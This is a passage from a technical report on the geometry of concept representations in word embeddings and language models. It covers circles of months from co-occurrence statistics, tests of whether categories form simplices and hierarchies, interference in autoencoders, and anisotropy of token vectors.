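The sine terms cancel because C is the same for s months ahead and s months back. The wave therefore keeps its pattern, which makes it an eigenvector, and the bracket is its eigenvalue λ_k. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Up to a common factor, the position of month t is

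$$\Bigl(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\ \dots\Bigr).$$

The first two coordinates place the months on a circle in calendar order. The next two go around twice a year, and later pairs go around more often, up to a single final wave that switches sign from each month to the next. If similarity declines smoothly as months get further apart, slower waves have larger eigenvalues, so a plot of the first two components shows the circle. The third component rises and falls twice a year and bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers call a "Pringle" after the crisp. This bending accounts for the up-and-down weave that Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral 7B.

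### A simplex and a circle from the same calculation

How circular the months look depends on C. Suppose, in an example invented for this report, that each month has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to each neighbour and 0 to all other months. The eigenvalues are then 1 + cos(2πk/12), which gives 2 for the constant pattern, 1.87 for each of the two yearly waves, and 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.13 and 0 for the faster ones. Subtracting the average removes the constant pattern, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to 10. The two yearly waves account for 3.73 of that, or 37 percent.

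If every pair of different months has a similarity of 0.5, all eleven remaining eigenvalues equal 0.5, so no direction stands out and the months form a regular simplex. The table compares both cases with a more gradual decline, in which similarity falls exponentially in both directions around the year.

| | Neighbours only | Gradual decline | All pairs alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity at one, three and six months | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.73, 0.41, 0.27 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
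| Variation in the yearly pair | 37% | 56% | 18% |
| Variation in the twice-yearly pair | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| Variation in all faster waves | 33% | 25% | 64% |
| Distance from January to February | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Distance from January to April | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Distance from January to July | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The simplex and the circle therefore arise from the same mechanism, factorising a table of similarities. They differ only in how the similarity of two months depends on the interval between them. An exact simplex requires the table to stay the same under any reordering of the months, while a circle requires only that it stay the same when every month moves along the calendar by the same number of places. This is an inference from the example that Karkada and colleagues do not make.

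A plot that shows a clean circle can also distort distances. In the first column, January is as far from April as from July, yet the first two components place all twelve months evenly around a circle. In that plot, July looks 3.9 times as far from January as February does, although the true ratio is 1.41.

The similarity of a month to itself also affects the distances between months. In the Wikipedia counts of Karkada and colleagues, the entries for a month with itself depart from the smooth curve that fits the other entries. They argue that this does not change the order of the components, because adding a constant to the diagonal raises every eigenvalue equally. But if we raise the self-similarity in the first column from 1 to 11, the leading pair's share falls to 20 percent, and the distances between months differ by only about 2 percent. The months then form a nearly regular simplex,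 but without noise the PCA plot would still show a perfect circle.

### Tests on word vectors and language models

Karkada and colleagues tested the symmetry by counting co-occurrences among the 25,000 most frequent words in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. Apart from the diagonal, the entries for pairs of months depended mainly on the interval between the months and fell roughly exponentially as it grew. The resulting word vectors formed the predicted loop, but "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, so the team left it out when computing the principal components.

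These vectors come from computing the eigenvectors of the table directly, without training a network. The match therefore supports the assumption about text. The claim that training finds the same eigenvectors rests on the earlier work on word2vec. The simplest version of the theory also assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia table has about as many negative as positive ones, so the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes.

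Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the test for months on text8, a Wikipedia extract of 17 million words, and counted "may" only where it meant the month. A table that depended only on the interval between two months explained 87 percent of the variation in the month entries. Storan and colleagues then rotated the predicted circles to fit the measured ones and compared each month's predicted and measured positions in the first four components. The average cosine was 0.96, against 0.35 when they shuffled the month names.

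The theory covers only word vectors, but Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. They gave it sentences of the form "The month of the year is January" and plotted the activations at the last token. The months formed a loop, with May moving into its proper place over successive layers. When the prompt was a month's name alone, May stayed out of place at every layer. Word counts cannot explain this correction, because it depends on the sentence in which the word appears.

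Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the loop depends on months appearing near other months. They replaced every entry for a pair of months with the value expected by chance, which removed the direct evidence that, for example, January and February are related. The months' 1,000-dimensional vectors still lay around a circle in the right order.

Their explanation is that many other words depend on the season. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and the reverse holds for "beach". Each seasonal word strengthens the same yearly wave, so the eigenvalue of that wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while only 144 entries were erased. In a smaller table, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Equal spacing is therefore harder to achieve, because even if all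 months appeared together equally often, each word in the rest of the vocabulary would also have to appear equally often with every month.

### Curves, maps and boxes

Historical years do not wrap around, so their table has edges, and the theory predicts an open curve instead of a loop. The slowest waves form an arc, and faster ones add ripples. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the many articles about those years. The theory also explains why a linear formula can recover the year from a strongly bent curve. A suitable sum of waves approximates a straight line, and each additional wave improves the approximation. Recovering the year this way therefore does not show that the years lie along a single direction.

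Concepts that vary in two dimensions give surfaces. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. The predicted components vary slowly across the map, and broadly similar patterns appeared in word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma, they first had to set aside the leading component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

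Storan and colleagues extended the argument to any symmetry that forms a mathematical group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. Major and minor chords can be transposed or inverted. In 371 chorales by Bach, a table with both symmetries explained 82 percent of the variation in chord co-occurrence, and the predicted positions matched the chord vectors with an average cosine of 0.98. For ChordBERT, a language model for chord sequences, the average cosine was 0.91, but this is weaker evidence because Storan and colleagues estimated the similarities for this prediction from ChordBERT's own activations. For stars and other objects in the sky, the theory predicts a sphere with ripples, and they found such patterns in five of seven language models.

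Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, assumed that each word has a list of binary attributes, such as royal or feminine, and that each attribute multiplies co-occurrence by its own factor. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the PMI table has one main eigenvector per attribute. The words then lie at the corners of a many-dimensional box. The step from "man" to "woman" runs parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", which explains the familiar word arithmetic. The box is longest along the attributes that affect co-occurrence most, so words that share these attributes form clusters.

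Korchinski and colleagues found that the PMI table for Wikipedia has a broad range of eigenvalues. Some earlier theories of word vectors had assumed that meanings spread evenly in all directions, which would make the eigenvalues equal. Equal spacing of the whole vocabulary would also require equal eigenvalues, so the finding is evidence against it, although small groups of words could still be equally spaced.

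When Karkada and colleagues combined seasonal and binary attributes in one model, the seasonal attributes formed a circle and the binary attributes formed a box, in perpendicular parts of the space. Their work does not explain hierarchical categories.

### Constructive interference

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues spread its features out because they were independent, so any overlap caused error. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the network but trained it on real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common words such as prepositions. Each training example uses ones and zeros to record which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They call the setting Bag-of-Words Superposition because the examples ignore word order. It has an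 advantage over a language model because its true features, the words themselves, are known.

For this network, an autoencoder that compresses its input to m numbers, the restored value of word i is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\Bigr),$$

where w_i is the direction for word i. The sum is the interference from the other words. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, a positive inner product between their directions helps the network restore "Christmas" when both are present. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. When "December" occurs without "Christmas", a negative offset b_i and the ReLU can still suppress the false signal.

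Suppose, as an ideal case, that the values for the twelve months, measured from their averages, always form a yearly sine wave, so that two dimensions are enough to describe them. The best linear autoencoder then arranges the months in a circle, with w_i · w_j equal to one sixth of the cosine of the angle between months i and j. The reconstruction is perfect, but each month's own term supplies only a sixth of its restored value, and the other eleven months supply the rest.

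Sharing directions in this way also needs smaller weights. To store words separately and filter out their interference, the network needs a direction of length close to one for each word, so the sum of squared weights is about equal to the number of words. A projection onto m shared directions needs a sum of only m, so for 10,000 words and m = 1,000, the sum falls from about 10,000 to 1,000. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it favours shared directions even in a network with a ReLU.

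To see the network switch between these solutions, Prieto and colleagues generated artificial data with twelve features that co-occurred like months, and varied the number of dimensions, m, from 2 to 12. A linear autoencoder kept the m strongest components at every size. With a ReLU, the network arranged the features in a circle when m was below 6, in antipodal pairs when m was 6 to 10, and in perpendicular directions when m was 12. The switch from a circle to pairs came at m = 6, the smallest size at which twelve features fit exactly as six antipodal pairs. The tips of equally long perpendicular vectors form a regular simplex, so the same data produced a circle in a narrow network and equal spacing in a wide one.

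Word2vec would keep its circle of months as dimensions are added. It scales each component by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the additional dimensions change the circle only slightly. The best linear autoencoder instead gives every component it keeps the same weight, however little the data vary along it, so the months form a simplex once it keeps all eleven components in which they differ. This contrast follows from the two formulas. We can't infer from it what a language model does with spare dimensions, because predicting the next token differs from both tasks.

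In the autoencoder trained on WikiText-103, with m = 1,000, the directions for the months formed a circle. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they co-occur with. A separate linear decoder, without a ReLU, recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 means perfect recovery. The network restored "Christmas" to just 0.2 when it was the only word in the input, and interference improved the result in 81 percent of the validation examples that contained the word. Interference mattered even more for "Beatles", which the network barely restored without related words.

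In the same networks, verbs, proper names and sports terms formed distinct clusters in a two-dimensional map of the directions when m = 200. The clusters were less distinct at m = 800 but became distinct again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly appeared in the right clusters, so a word's place in the right cluster does not show that the network represents it accurately.

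The groups changed at different sizes. As m increased, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the Roman numerals were still in order. Prieto and colleagues suggest that frequent words get more capacity, which would let the months separate first. A language model could likewise spread out common concepts and keep rarer ones on curves, so a result for months may not hold for other concepts.

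*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) distinguishes the overlap between two feature directions from the effect of that overlap. It measures the effect as "effective interference", which also depends on how often and how strongly the two features are active together. If the features never occur together, their effective interference is zero, even if their directions overlap heavily. The paper calls an interaction "constructive" if it lengthens the combined vector, whether or not it makes the reconstruction more accurate, which differs from how Prieto and colleagues use the term. Under either definition, cosines alone are not enough to determine whether an overlap is harmful.

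Prieto and colleagues found similar loops and clusters with another collection of web text and in a two-layer transformer. They trained the transformer to report which words had already appeared, a task much closer to the autoencoder's than to next-token prediction. The autoencoder also uses the same weights to compress and restore its input, and Prieto and colleagues leave networks with separate weights to future work. They don't have a complete theory of when networks exploit interference and when they filter it out.

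### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Some circles appear even when the inputs are uncorrelated. To explain them, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "January", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as an angle or a latitude, and a linear formula can recover it. The months in the autoencoder are presence-coding features that form a circle because of correlations and limited space. A network also produces a circle when its task requires it to store the sine and cosine of an angle.

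Two small networks illustrated value coding. One learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The other learned the compass directions between a thousand US cities. Each pair of inputs occurred only once, so no two numbers or cities were correlated. Even so, the number embeddings contained circles, and a linear formula fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98.

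Prieto and colleagues then kept only the value-coding directions of these embeddings and replaced the other dimensions, more than 90 percent of the total, with averages. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent for the map and from 100 to 94 percent for addition. When they removed only the value-coding directions, accuracy fell to 22 percent for the map and 3 percent for addition. The circle and the map were therefore necessary for the task in these small networks.

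Even when inputs are uncorrelated, a network can learn how they are related from the answers. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, trained small networks to add two numbers between 11 and 20 to a third number. In one version, each of the ten numbers appeared with the same range of third numbers, so co-occurrence in the input could not reveal their order. But the sums differed, and the embeddings quickly fell into numerical order. In a modular version, only the combination of inputs and answers distinguished the ten numbers. A linear network failed to learn this version, and its ten embeddings ended up pointing in nearly the same direction, while a non-linear network learned it and put them in order. Yao and Xu also trained models with the architecture of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on ordinary text and found that similar statistics matched the strongest similarities between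 embeddings.

Prieto and colleagues conclude from the autoencoder results that a circle of months can arise from compression alone, since the network only has to reconstruct a list of words and never has to count or calculate with months. A circle in a language model is therefore compatible with the view that each month has its own fixed direction. Value-coding features are harder to reconcile with the linear representation hypothesis, because doubling a stored cosine gives a different angle or an impossible value, whereas doubling the strength of "January" would mean more January.

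Prieto and colleagues propose to tell the two cases apart by checking whether a shape matches the co-occurrence of the features. This works for their small networks, where either the correlations or the task is missing. Language models have both, since they train on text in which months are correlated and also answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. A model could learn the circle from word statistics and then use it to calculate the answer, so a match with co-occurrence does not rule out a role in computation. To find out whether the model uses the circle, researchers have to change its activations and observe its answers.

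## Measuring categories and hierarchies in vocabulary vectors

Months have an order, but most nouns belong to a hierarchy instead, as owls are a kind of bird and birds are a kind of animal. Unembeddings are convenient for studying the shape of such a hierarchy because each token has just one, and it directly affects the token's score. Park and colleagues used this link between unembeddings and scores to work out what shape a hierarchy should have. They then looked for that shape in Gemma-2B, a predecessor of the Gemma 2 2B that Karkada and colleagues studied. Their paper is the main source for the claim that language models represent categories as simplices, though critics soon found the same shapes in nonsensical categories.

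### Giving a concept a direction and a length

The score of token y after text x is λ(x)·γ(y), where λ(x) is the final state and γ(y) the unembedding. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities. We can therefore subtract the same vector from every unembedding, multiply the results by any invertible matrix, and compensate in the final states, and the model's output stays the same. This also means that the output does not determine the angles between unembeddings. Park and colleagues settle the matter by whitening the whole vocabulary:

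$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\bigl(\gamma(y) - \mathrm{E}[\gamma]\bigr),$$

where E[γ] is the average unembedding and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The choice comes from their earlier work. They wanted coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as male versus female and English versus French, have perpendicular directions, and they use whitening to estimate them.

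A vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely when we add it to the final state, but it should not favour cats over dogs. Adding α times a vector ℓ multiplies the odds of "cat" against "dog" by exp(α ℓ·(g(cat) − g(dog))). The odds stay the same only if ℓ has the same inner product with both words. Every animal word must therefore have one common inner product with ℓ, and all other words must share a lower one, which becomes zero if we choose the origin suitably. For an ℓ of length one, the gap between the two values is a number b, and Park and colleagues make b the length of the concept's vector. A concept w then has a vector ℓ_w with

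$$\ell_w\cdot g(y) = \lVert \ell_w\rVert^2 \ \text{ if } y \text{ belongs to } w, \qquad \ell_w\cdot g(y) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Adding or subtracting concepts, as in "bird" minus "mammal", gives a definite vector only if each concept has a length as well as a direction.

### Why refinements should be perpendicular

The mammal vector minus the animal vector has an inner product of zero with words for plants or tools, a negative one with words for animals that are not mammals, and a higher one with words for mammals. This difference therefore encodes what separates mammals from other animals. Adding the animal vector must not change that contrast, so the animal vector and the difference must be perpendicular in the whitened coordinates. The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a perpendicular refinement, the dog vector adds a further refinement, and so on down the hierarchy.

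Suppose that the vectors for animal, plant and all the refinements below them have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Birds and mammals are then 1.41 apart, and birds and trees are 2 apart. So even in its ideal form, this geometry does not space all concepts equally. Members of the same category may be equally spaced, but the distance between members of different categories depends on how far up the hierarchy the categories meet.

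The argument for simplices assumes that the model can produce any probability distribution over a set of mutually exclusive categories. If the vectors for three categories lay on one line, moving along it to favour the third category would also change the odds between the first two. If the vectors form a triangle, the model can favour the third category without changing those odds by moving at right angles to the side that joins the first two. By the same reasoning, k categories need k − 1 dimensions.

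This proof does not require the simplex to have equal sides. Twelve months on a perfectly flat circle would violate its assumption, because no final state could split the probability between January and July while making all other months unlikely. A circle with slight ripples in nine more dimensions would satisfy the assumption, provided the final state can be long enough for the ripples to sufficiently affect the probabilities, so the theorem is compatible with a visible loop of months.

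### The WordNet tests

WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Park and colleagues took from it 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category they looked for a direction along which its words have a high average and vary little. With g_w for the vector of a random word in the category, the estimate is

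$$\ell_w = (u\cdot \mathrm{E}[g_w])\,u, \qquad u \propto \mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathrm{E}[g_w],$$

where u has length one and † marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. They fitted the vector to 70 percent of a category's words and tested it on the rest. After division by ‖ℓ_w‖², the inner product should be 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members came out near 1 and random words near 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vocabulary, so that each word received another word's vector, held-out members also fell to about 0.

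Categories that are close in WordNet also had similar vectors. Shuffling the vectors among words removed the similarity between siblings such as "bird" and "mammal", but not between parents and children, because a child's words are still among its parent's words. To test for the predicted right angles, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors, and found it was close to zero throughout the hierarchy. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

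The right angles depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues only subtracted the average unembedding, the cosines were no longer close to zero.

They also calculated the effect of adding a concept vector to the final state. Moving from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log odds of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06. Moving from "scientist" to "contestant" produced an intended change of 14.4 and a change of −0.15 in the contrast between athletes and players. These numbers are weaker evidence than an experiment on a running model. The change in log odds is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between two unembeddings, regardless of the text, so the test measures the same vocabulary vectors again. The estimates also used all the words, including those in the test. Although the average side effect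 in the first example is close to zero, its standard deviation is 1.2, enough to change the odds within a typical pair by a factor of about three.

### The same shapes from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the original code on categories that should not have this geometry. One set contained words for emotions, grouped into categories such as joy, sadness and anger. The researchers expected words for joy to have negative values along the sadness direction, since the two emotions are opposites, but the values clustered around zero. Another set had five categories of unrelated things. One category included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". In three dimensions, these categories formed a simplex much like the one for mammals, birds and fish. The animal categories also formed simplices, with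 the same right angles, when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembeddings with a matrix of random numbers.

An example from their post shows how a meaningless hierarchy passes the test. Six tokens, a to f, have perpendicular vectors of length one. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", the rest are "rubes", and a is also a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. The vector for bleggs is (a + b + c)/3 and the vector for lants is a. Their difference is (2a − b − c)/3, and its inner product with the blegg vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. The difference is therefore perpendicular to the blegg vector, even though the categories have nothing to do with language.

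Whitening can make the vectors exactly perpendicular if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. Gemma has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so most pairs can only be nearly perpendicular, but whitening fixes the typical overlap in advance. If the V whitened vectors all have the same length, they satisfy

$$\frac{1}{V^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos^2(g_i, g_j) = \frac{1}{d},$$

which for Gemma means a typical cosine of about 0.022, the same as for random vectors. This holds whatever the model has learned. Training affects only which pairs overlap more than that and which overlap less.

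Nearly perpendicular word vectors alone do not produce the predicted right angle. If the vectors for a child and a parent were perpendicular and equally long, the child vector minus the parent vector would have a cosine of −0.71 with the parent. The cosine is zero only when the inner product of child and parent equals the squared length of the parent. Overlapping word lists make this happen. Suppose a parent category has N perpendicular words, each with a vector of squared length d, and its concept vector is their average. The squared length of that average is d/N. If a child category contains any subset of the same words, the inner product of its average with the parent is also d/N. Park and colleagues give a similar derivation in an appendix to explain why their shuffled vectors also pass the test.

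The plots are even less informative. A commenter on Golechha and colleagues' post noted that, judging by the original code, the vertical axis in the animal plot is the part of the mammal vector perpendicular to the animal vector. Axes constructed this way are at right angles for any two categories.

### Why almost anything forms a simplex

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. For three points it is a triangle with its interior, and for four points a tetrahedron. A category is not a corner of the shape if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, as the centre of a triangle lies inside the hull of the three corners. Golechha and colleagues point out that this almost never happens by chance in high-dimensional space. The hull of four points is at most three-dimensional, so it has no volume in 2,048 dimensions, and a random point falls inside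 it with probability zero.

Even a much larger number of points does not change this quickly. Suppose that x is a weighted average of points v_i, with weights w_i that are not negative and add up to one. Then

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 = \sum_i w_i\, v_i\cdot x \ \le\ \lVert x\rVert \,\max_i \lVert v_i\rVert\cos(v_i, x).$$

If x lies in the hull of a set of points and its cosine with each of them is at most 0.1, x can be at most a tenth as long as the longest of them. Random vectors of similar length therefore each lie outside the hull of the others until there are so many that some have nearly the same direction. We would expect any handful of categories to form a simplex, so we learn almost nothing about the model from seeing one in a plot.

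### What survives better controls

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to a revised version of the paper that added them. The results described above include these baselines. Park also objected to the plot of joy and sadness. Its axes come from the vectors for sadness and for all emotions, so it contains no information about the vector for joy. When Park estimated the vectors for joy and sadness, the cosine between them was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68. The positive cosine between these opposites may reflect a shared component, since both words name emotions. The second cosine shows that categories do not automatically pass the test for a parent and child, whether they are unrelated or related in some other way.

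One of the new baselines replaces each parent with a random category. The cosines then move far from zero, and Park and colleagues correctly conclude that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles. But any pair of unrelated vectors would give a strongly negative cosine here, as the −0.71 above illustrates, so the baseline cannot distinguish a hierarchy of meanings from overlapping word lists.

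Splitting the data is a better control. Park and colleagues drew 70 percent of the words independently for each category, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The cosines stayed near zero with the original vectors but fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors. The sampling explains the size of that drop. Suppose a child has half its parent's words, and all the words are perpendicular to one another. After the split, the inner product of child and parent is still d/N on average, but the parent's squared length rises to d/(0.7N) because it averages over fewer words. The cosine should then be about −0.24.

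Real categories avoid this drop if their words have enough in common, because two different samples of animal words then have nearly the same average. The split test is therefore evidence that categories have a stable shared direction, but it is weaker evidence for the exact right angles. If concept vectors were plain averages and each word in a category belonged to exactly one of its children, the differences between children and parent would average to zero, and so would the inner products of those differences with the parent. Only the spread around zero could then be evidence for or against the theory. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than the plain average, though they describe the two as similar.

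The paper's best evidence comes from held-out words and from the similarity between the vectors of sibling categories. A nonsense category also has a vector, but that vector doesn't predict further members, and the vectors of unrelated categories are not similar. Park describes the paper's contribution to the simplex question as defining vectors with a magnitude, which gives each corner a position as well as a direction. The average of 100 random, perpendicular word vectors is only a tenth as long as a single word vector, and the average gets longer the more the words share. A corner far from the origin would therefore be evidence that a category's words have something in common, but the presence of corners alone is not.

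None of these results shows that the members of a category are equally far apart. The similarity of siblings is evidence against equal spacing across the whole vocabulary.

### Coarse splits before fine ones

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the explanation of loops and maps from word counts to hierarchies. They counted how often nouns occur within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, after excluding words whose meaning in WordNet was ambiguous. On average, co-occurrence fell steeply with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy. For words t steps apart, they fitted the entries of the co-occurrence table from the previous section with the curve

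$$f(t) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,t}.$$

The value falls with distance in the tree, from 0.57 for a parent and child to 0.17 for siblings and 0.01 for words four steps apart. The decline persists among pairs whose common ancestors are equally deep in the tree, so the more specific common ancestors of nearby words don't fully explain it.

The theory assumes that the table depends only on this distance and that each word in the tree has two children, down to some depth. Swapping the two branches below a word then leaves the table unchanged. We can multiply the table by a pattern that is positive on the plant branch, negative on the animal branch and zero for "organism". The contributions from the two branches cancel for any word outside them, and the result has opposite signs on the two branches. The table therefore has eigenvectors that contrast the two branches, and the same holds at every fork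 further down. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading contrast at a higher fork has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading contrast at a lower one, provided that similarity is positive and always falls with distance. The principal components should therefore separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish. Nava and Wyart also extend the result to trees with more than two branches per word.

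The smallest tree that shows the effect has seven words: organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish. The table gives its eigenvalues under the fitted curve. For comparison, it also gives the eigenvalues when all pairs of words have the same average similarity, so that the seven words form a regular simplex.

| Pattern | Hierarchy | All pairs alike |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign for all seven words | 3.47 | 3.35 |
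| Plants against animals | 2.71 | 1.74 |
| Flower against tree, and bird against fish | 1.80 each | 1.74 each |
| Three remaining patterns | 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06 | 1.74 each |

The first pattern does not distinguish the branches. In the hierarchy, the contrast between plants and animals stands out among the other patterns, whereas the simplex has no preferred contrast.

The difference is barely visible in the distances. In the hierarchy, bird and fish are 1.90 apart and bird and flower are 1.98 apart, a gap of about 4 percent. As with the months, each word's similarity to itself is large, here 1.97, so the points form a nearly regular simplex. Only the small departures from equal spacing contain information about meaning.

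To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart drew up to 5,000 trees of 15 words below each suitable word in WordNet. They compared the components computed from the fitted curve with those of two sets of measured vectors, one computed from the Wikipedia counts in the manner of word2vec and the other consisting of Gemma 2B's whitened unembeddings. Components with equal eigenvalues can mix freely, so individual components are not comparable. Nava and Wyart instead measured the overlap between the spaces that the first k components span:

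$$\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_k^{\top}V_k\rVert_F^2,$$

where the columns of U_k and V_k are the measured and predicted components, and the double bars with F mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical spaces and k/15 on average for random ones. Both sets of vectors matched the theory much better than vectors with shuffled labels, for trees of organisms, for trees of words about cognition, and across the suitable starting words in general.

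The Gemma result held with and without whitening, so it depends less on the choice of coordinates than the right angles of Park and colleagues do. Its scope is still limited, because the trees were chosen to be regular, the words have one dominant meaning, and the theory describes average co-occurrence while individual pairs vary. The shuffled labels also put unrelated words into each tree, which makes them a weak baseline.

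Nava and Wyart then applied the test of Park and colleagues to artificial vectors built from the fitted curve alone, without a language model. The differences between child and parent were nearly perpendicular to the parent, even with separate samples of 70 percent of the words, but not when the parents were random. Contrary to the original argument, the right angles therefore do not require a model that keeps its concepts separate so that it can adjust each one independently. Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that function does not drive the arrangement. But as with the loop of months, the model may still use the shape even if word statistics match it.

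### Hierarchies in the intermediate layers

Unembeddings cannot represent "Babe Ruth" or "Eastern Asia" with a single vector, since each name consists of several tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies in activations instead. They used places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, with chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. For each kind of hierarchy and each level, they approximated the model's own computation from child to parent by a linear map,

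$$R(s) = Ws + b,$$

where s is the activation at the last token of the child's name. W records, averaged over examples, how small changes in s affect a later activation that represents the parent. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction in which places in Japan should lie.

To test these directions, Sakata and colleagues assigned each new name to the parent whose direction had the largest inner product with the name's activation. They fitted the maps on some branches and tested them on others, for example fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the assignments were correct for 68 percent of places, 89 percent of people and 93 percent of organisations, but only 52 percent of research topics. Averaging the activations of known children instead gave 41, 47, 35 and 29 percent, respectively. These figures cover only names that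 the model had placed correctly in a multiple-choice test.

Adding the direction for a new parent and subtracting the direction for the old one also made the new parent a more probable answer than the old one for 67 percent of places and 35 percent of research topics. In Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, the method still identified the parents of most names but often failed to change the answer. On a set of examples shared by all four models, it succeeded for 12 percent of organisms. The model therefore does not always rely on a direction that identifies a category.

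The scores peaked when the inverted maps kept about 150 to 250 of the models' roughly 3,000 to 5,000 activation dimensions. That is a small part of the whole space, but far more than a curve or surface needs. The dimensions also differed between subjects. A map fitted to places could often identify the parents of people or organisms, but its success rate for changing answers dropped sharply, to almost zero for some pairs of subjects.

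Plots of the directions showed clusters for branches such as Asia and Africa, with the levels of the hierarchy separated within each cluster. The clusters resemble the coarse splits that Nava and Wyart predict for vocabulary vectors, but the separation of levels may partly come from the method, because each level has its own map. Sakata and colleagues also used persistent homology, which records clusters and holes at different scales, to compare the overall shapes of the sets of directions. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text. The comparison is not quite even, because the hierarchies had passed through the fitted maps and the ordinary nouns had not.

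These experiments extend the evidence for hierarchies beyond the vocabulary, but they do not measure how far apart the members of a category are. Identifying Japan as the parent of Osaka requires only that the vectors for Japanese places point more towards "Japan" than towards any other country. This could happen whether the countries sat at the corners of a regular simplex or were arranged by region.

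## Spread and local dimension of the whole cloud of token vectors

Months, emotions and animals are small groups that researchers chose because they knew what shape to look for. The whole vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of which don't belong to a group with an expected shape. Researchers studying the complete table of embeddings therefore ask more generally whether the vectors point in all directions or crowd to one side, and how many directions the vectors near a given token spread in.

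### Crowding into a cone

If vectors covered the hypersphere evenly, two random tokens would have a cosine near zero on average. In many models, even unrelated tokens or texts have clearly positive cosines because their vectors crowd into a cone around a common direction. Researchers call this anisotropy. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures it in two ways, by the average cosine of random pairs and by the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. For a large set of vectors of equal length, the first measure is the square of the second:

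$$\text{average cosine} = \left(\frac{\lVert \text{average vector}\rVert}{\text{average length}}\right)^2.$$

A high average cosine therefore means that the vectors have a large part in common.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to studies from 2018 and 2019, which treated the cone as a defect because it made unrelated words look alike. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites an average cosine of about 0.99 (an angle of about 8 degrees) for text vectors from BERT, an early Google model. It reports 0.9999 (less than 1 degree) for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a small language model that is not a transformer.

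Subtracting the average vector removes the cone but leaves every distance unchanged. If the vectors have length one and an average cosine of c, their average squared length after the subtraction is 1 − c. At c = 0.99, the resulting vectors are about a tenth as long as the originals, and they contain all the differences between texts. A high average cosine is therefore not evidence for either picture.

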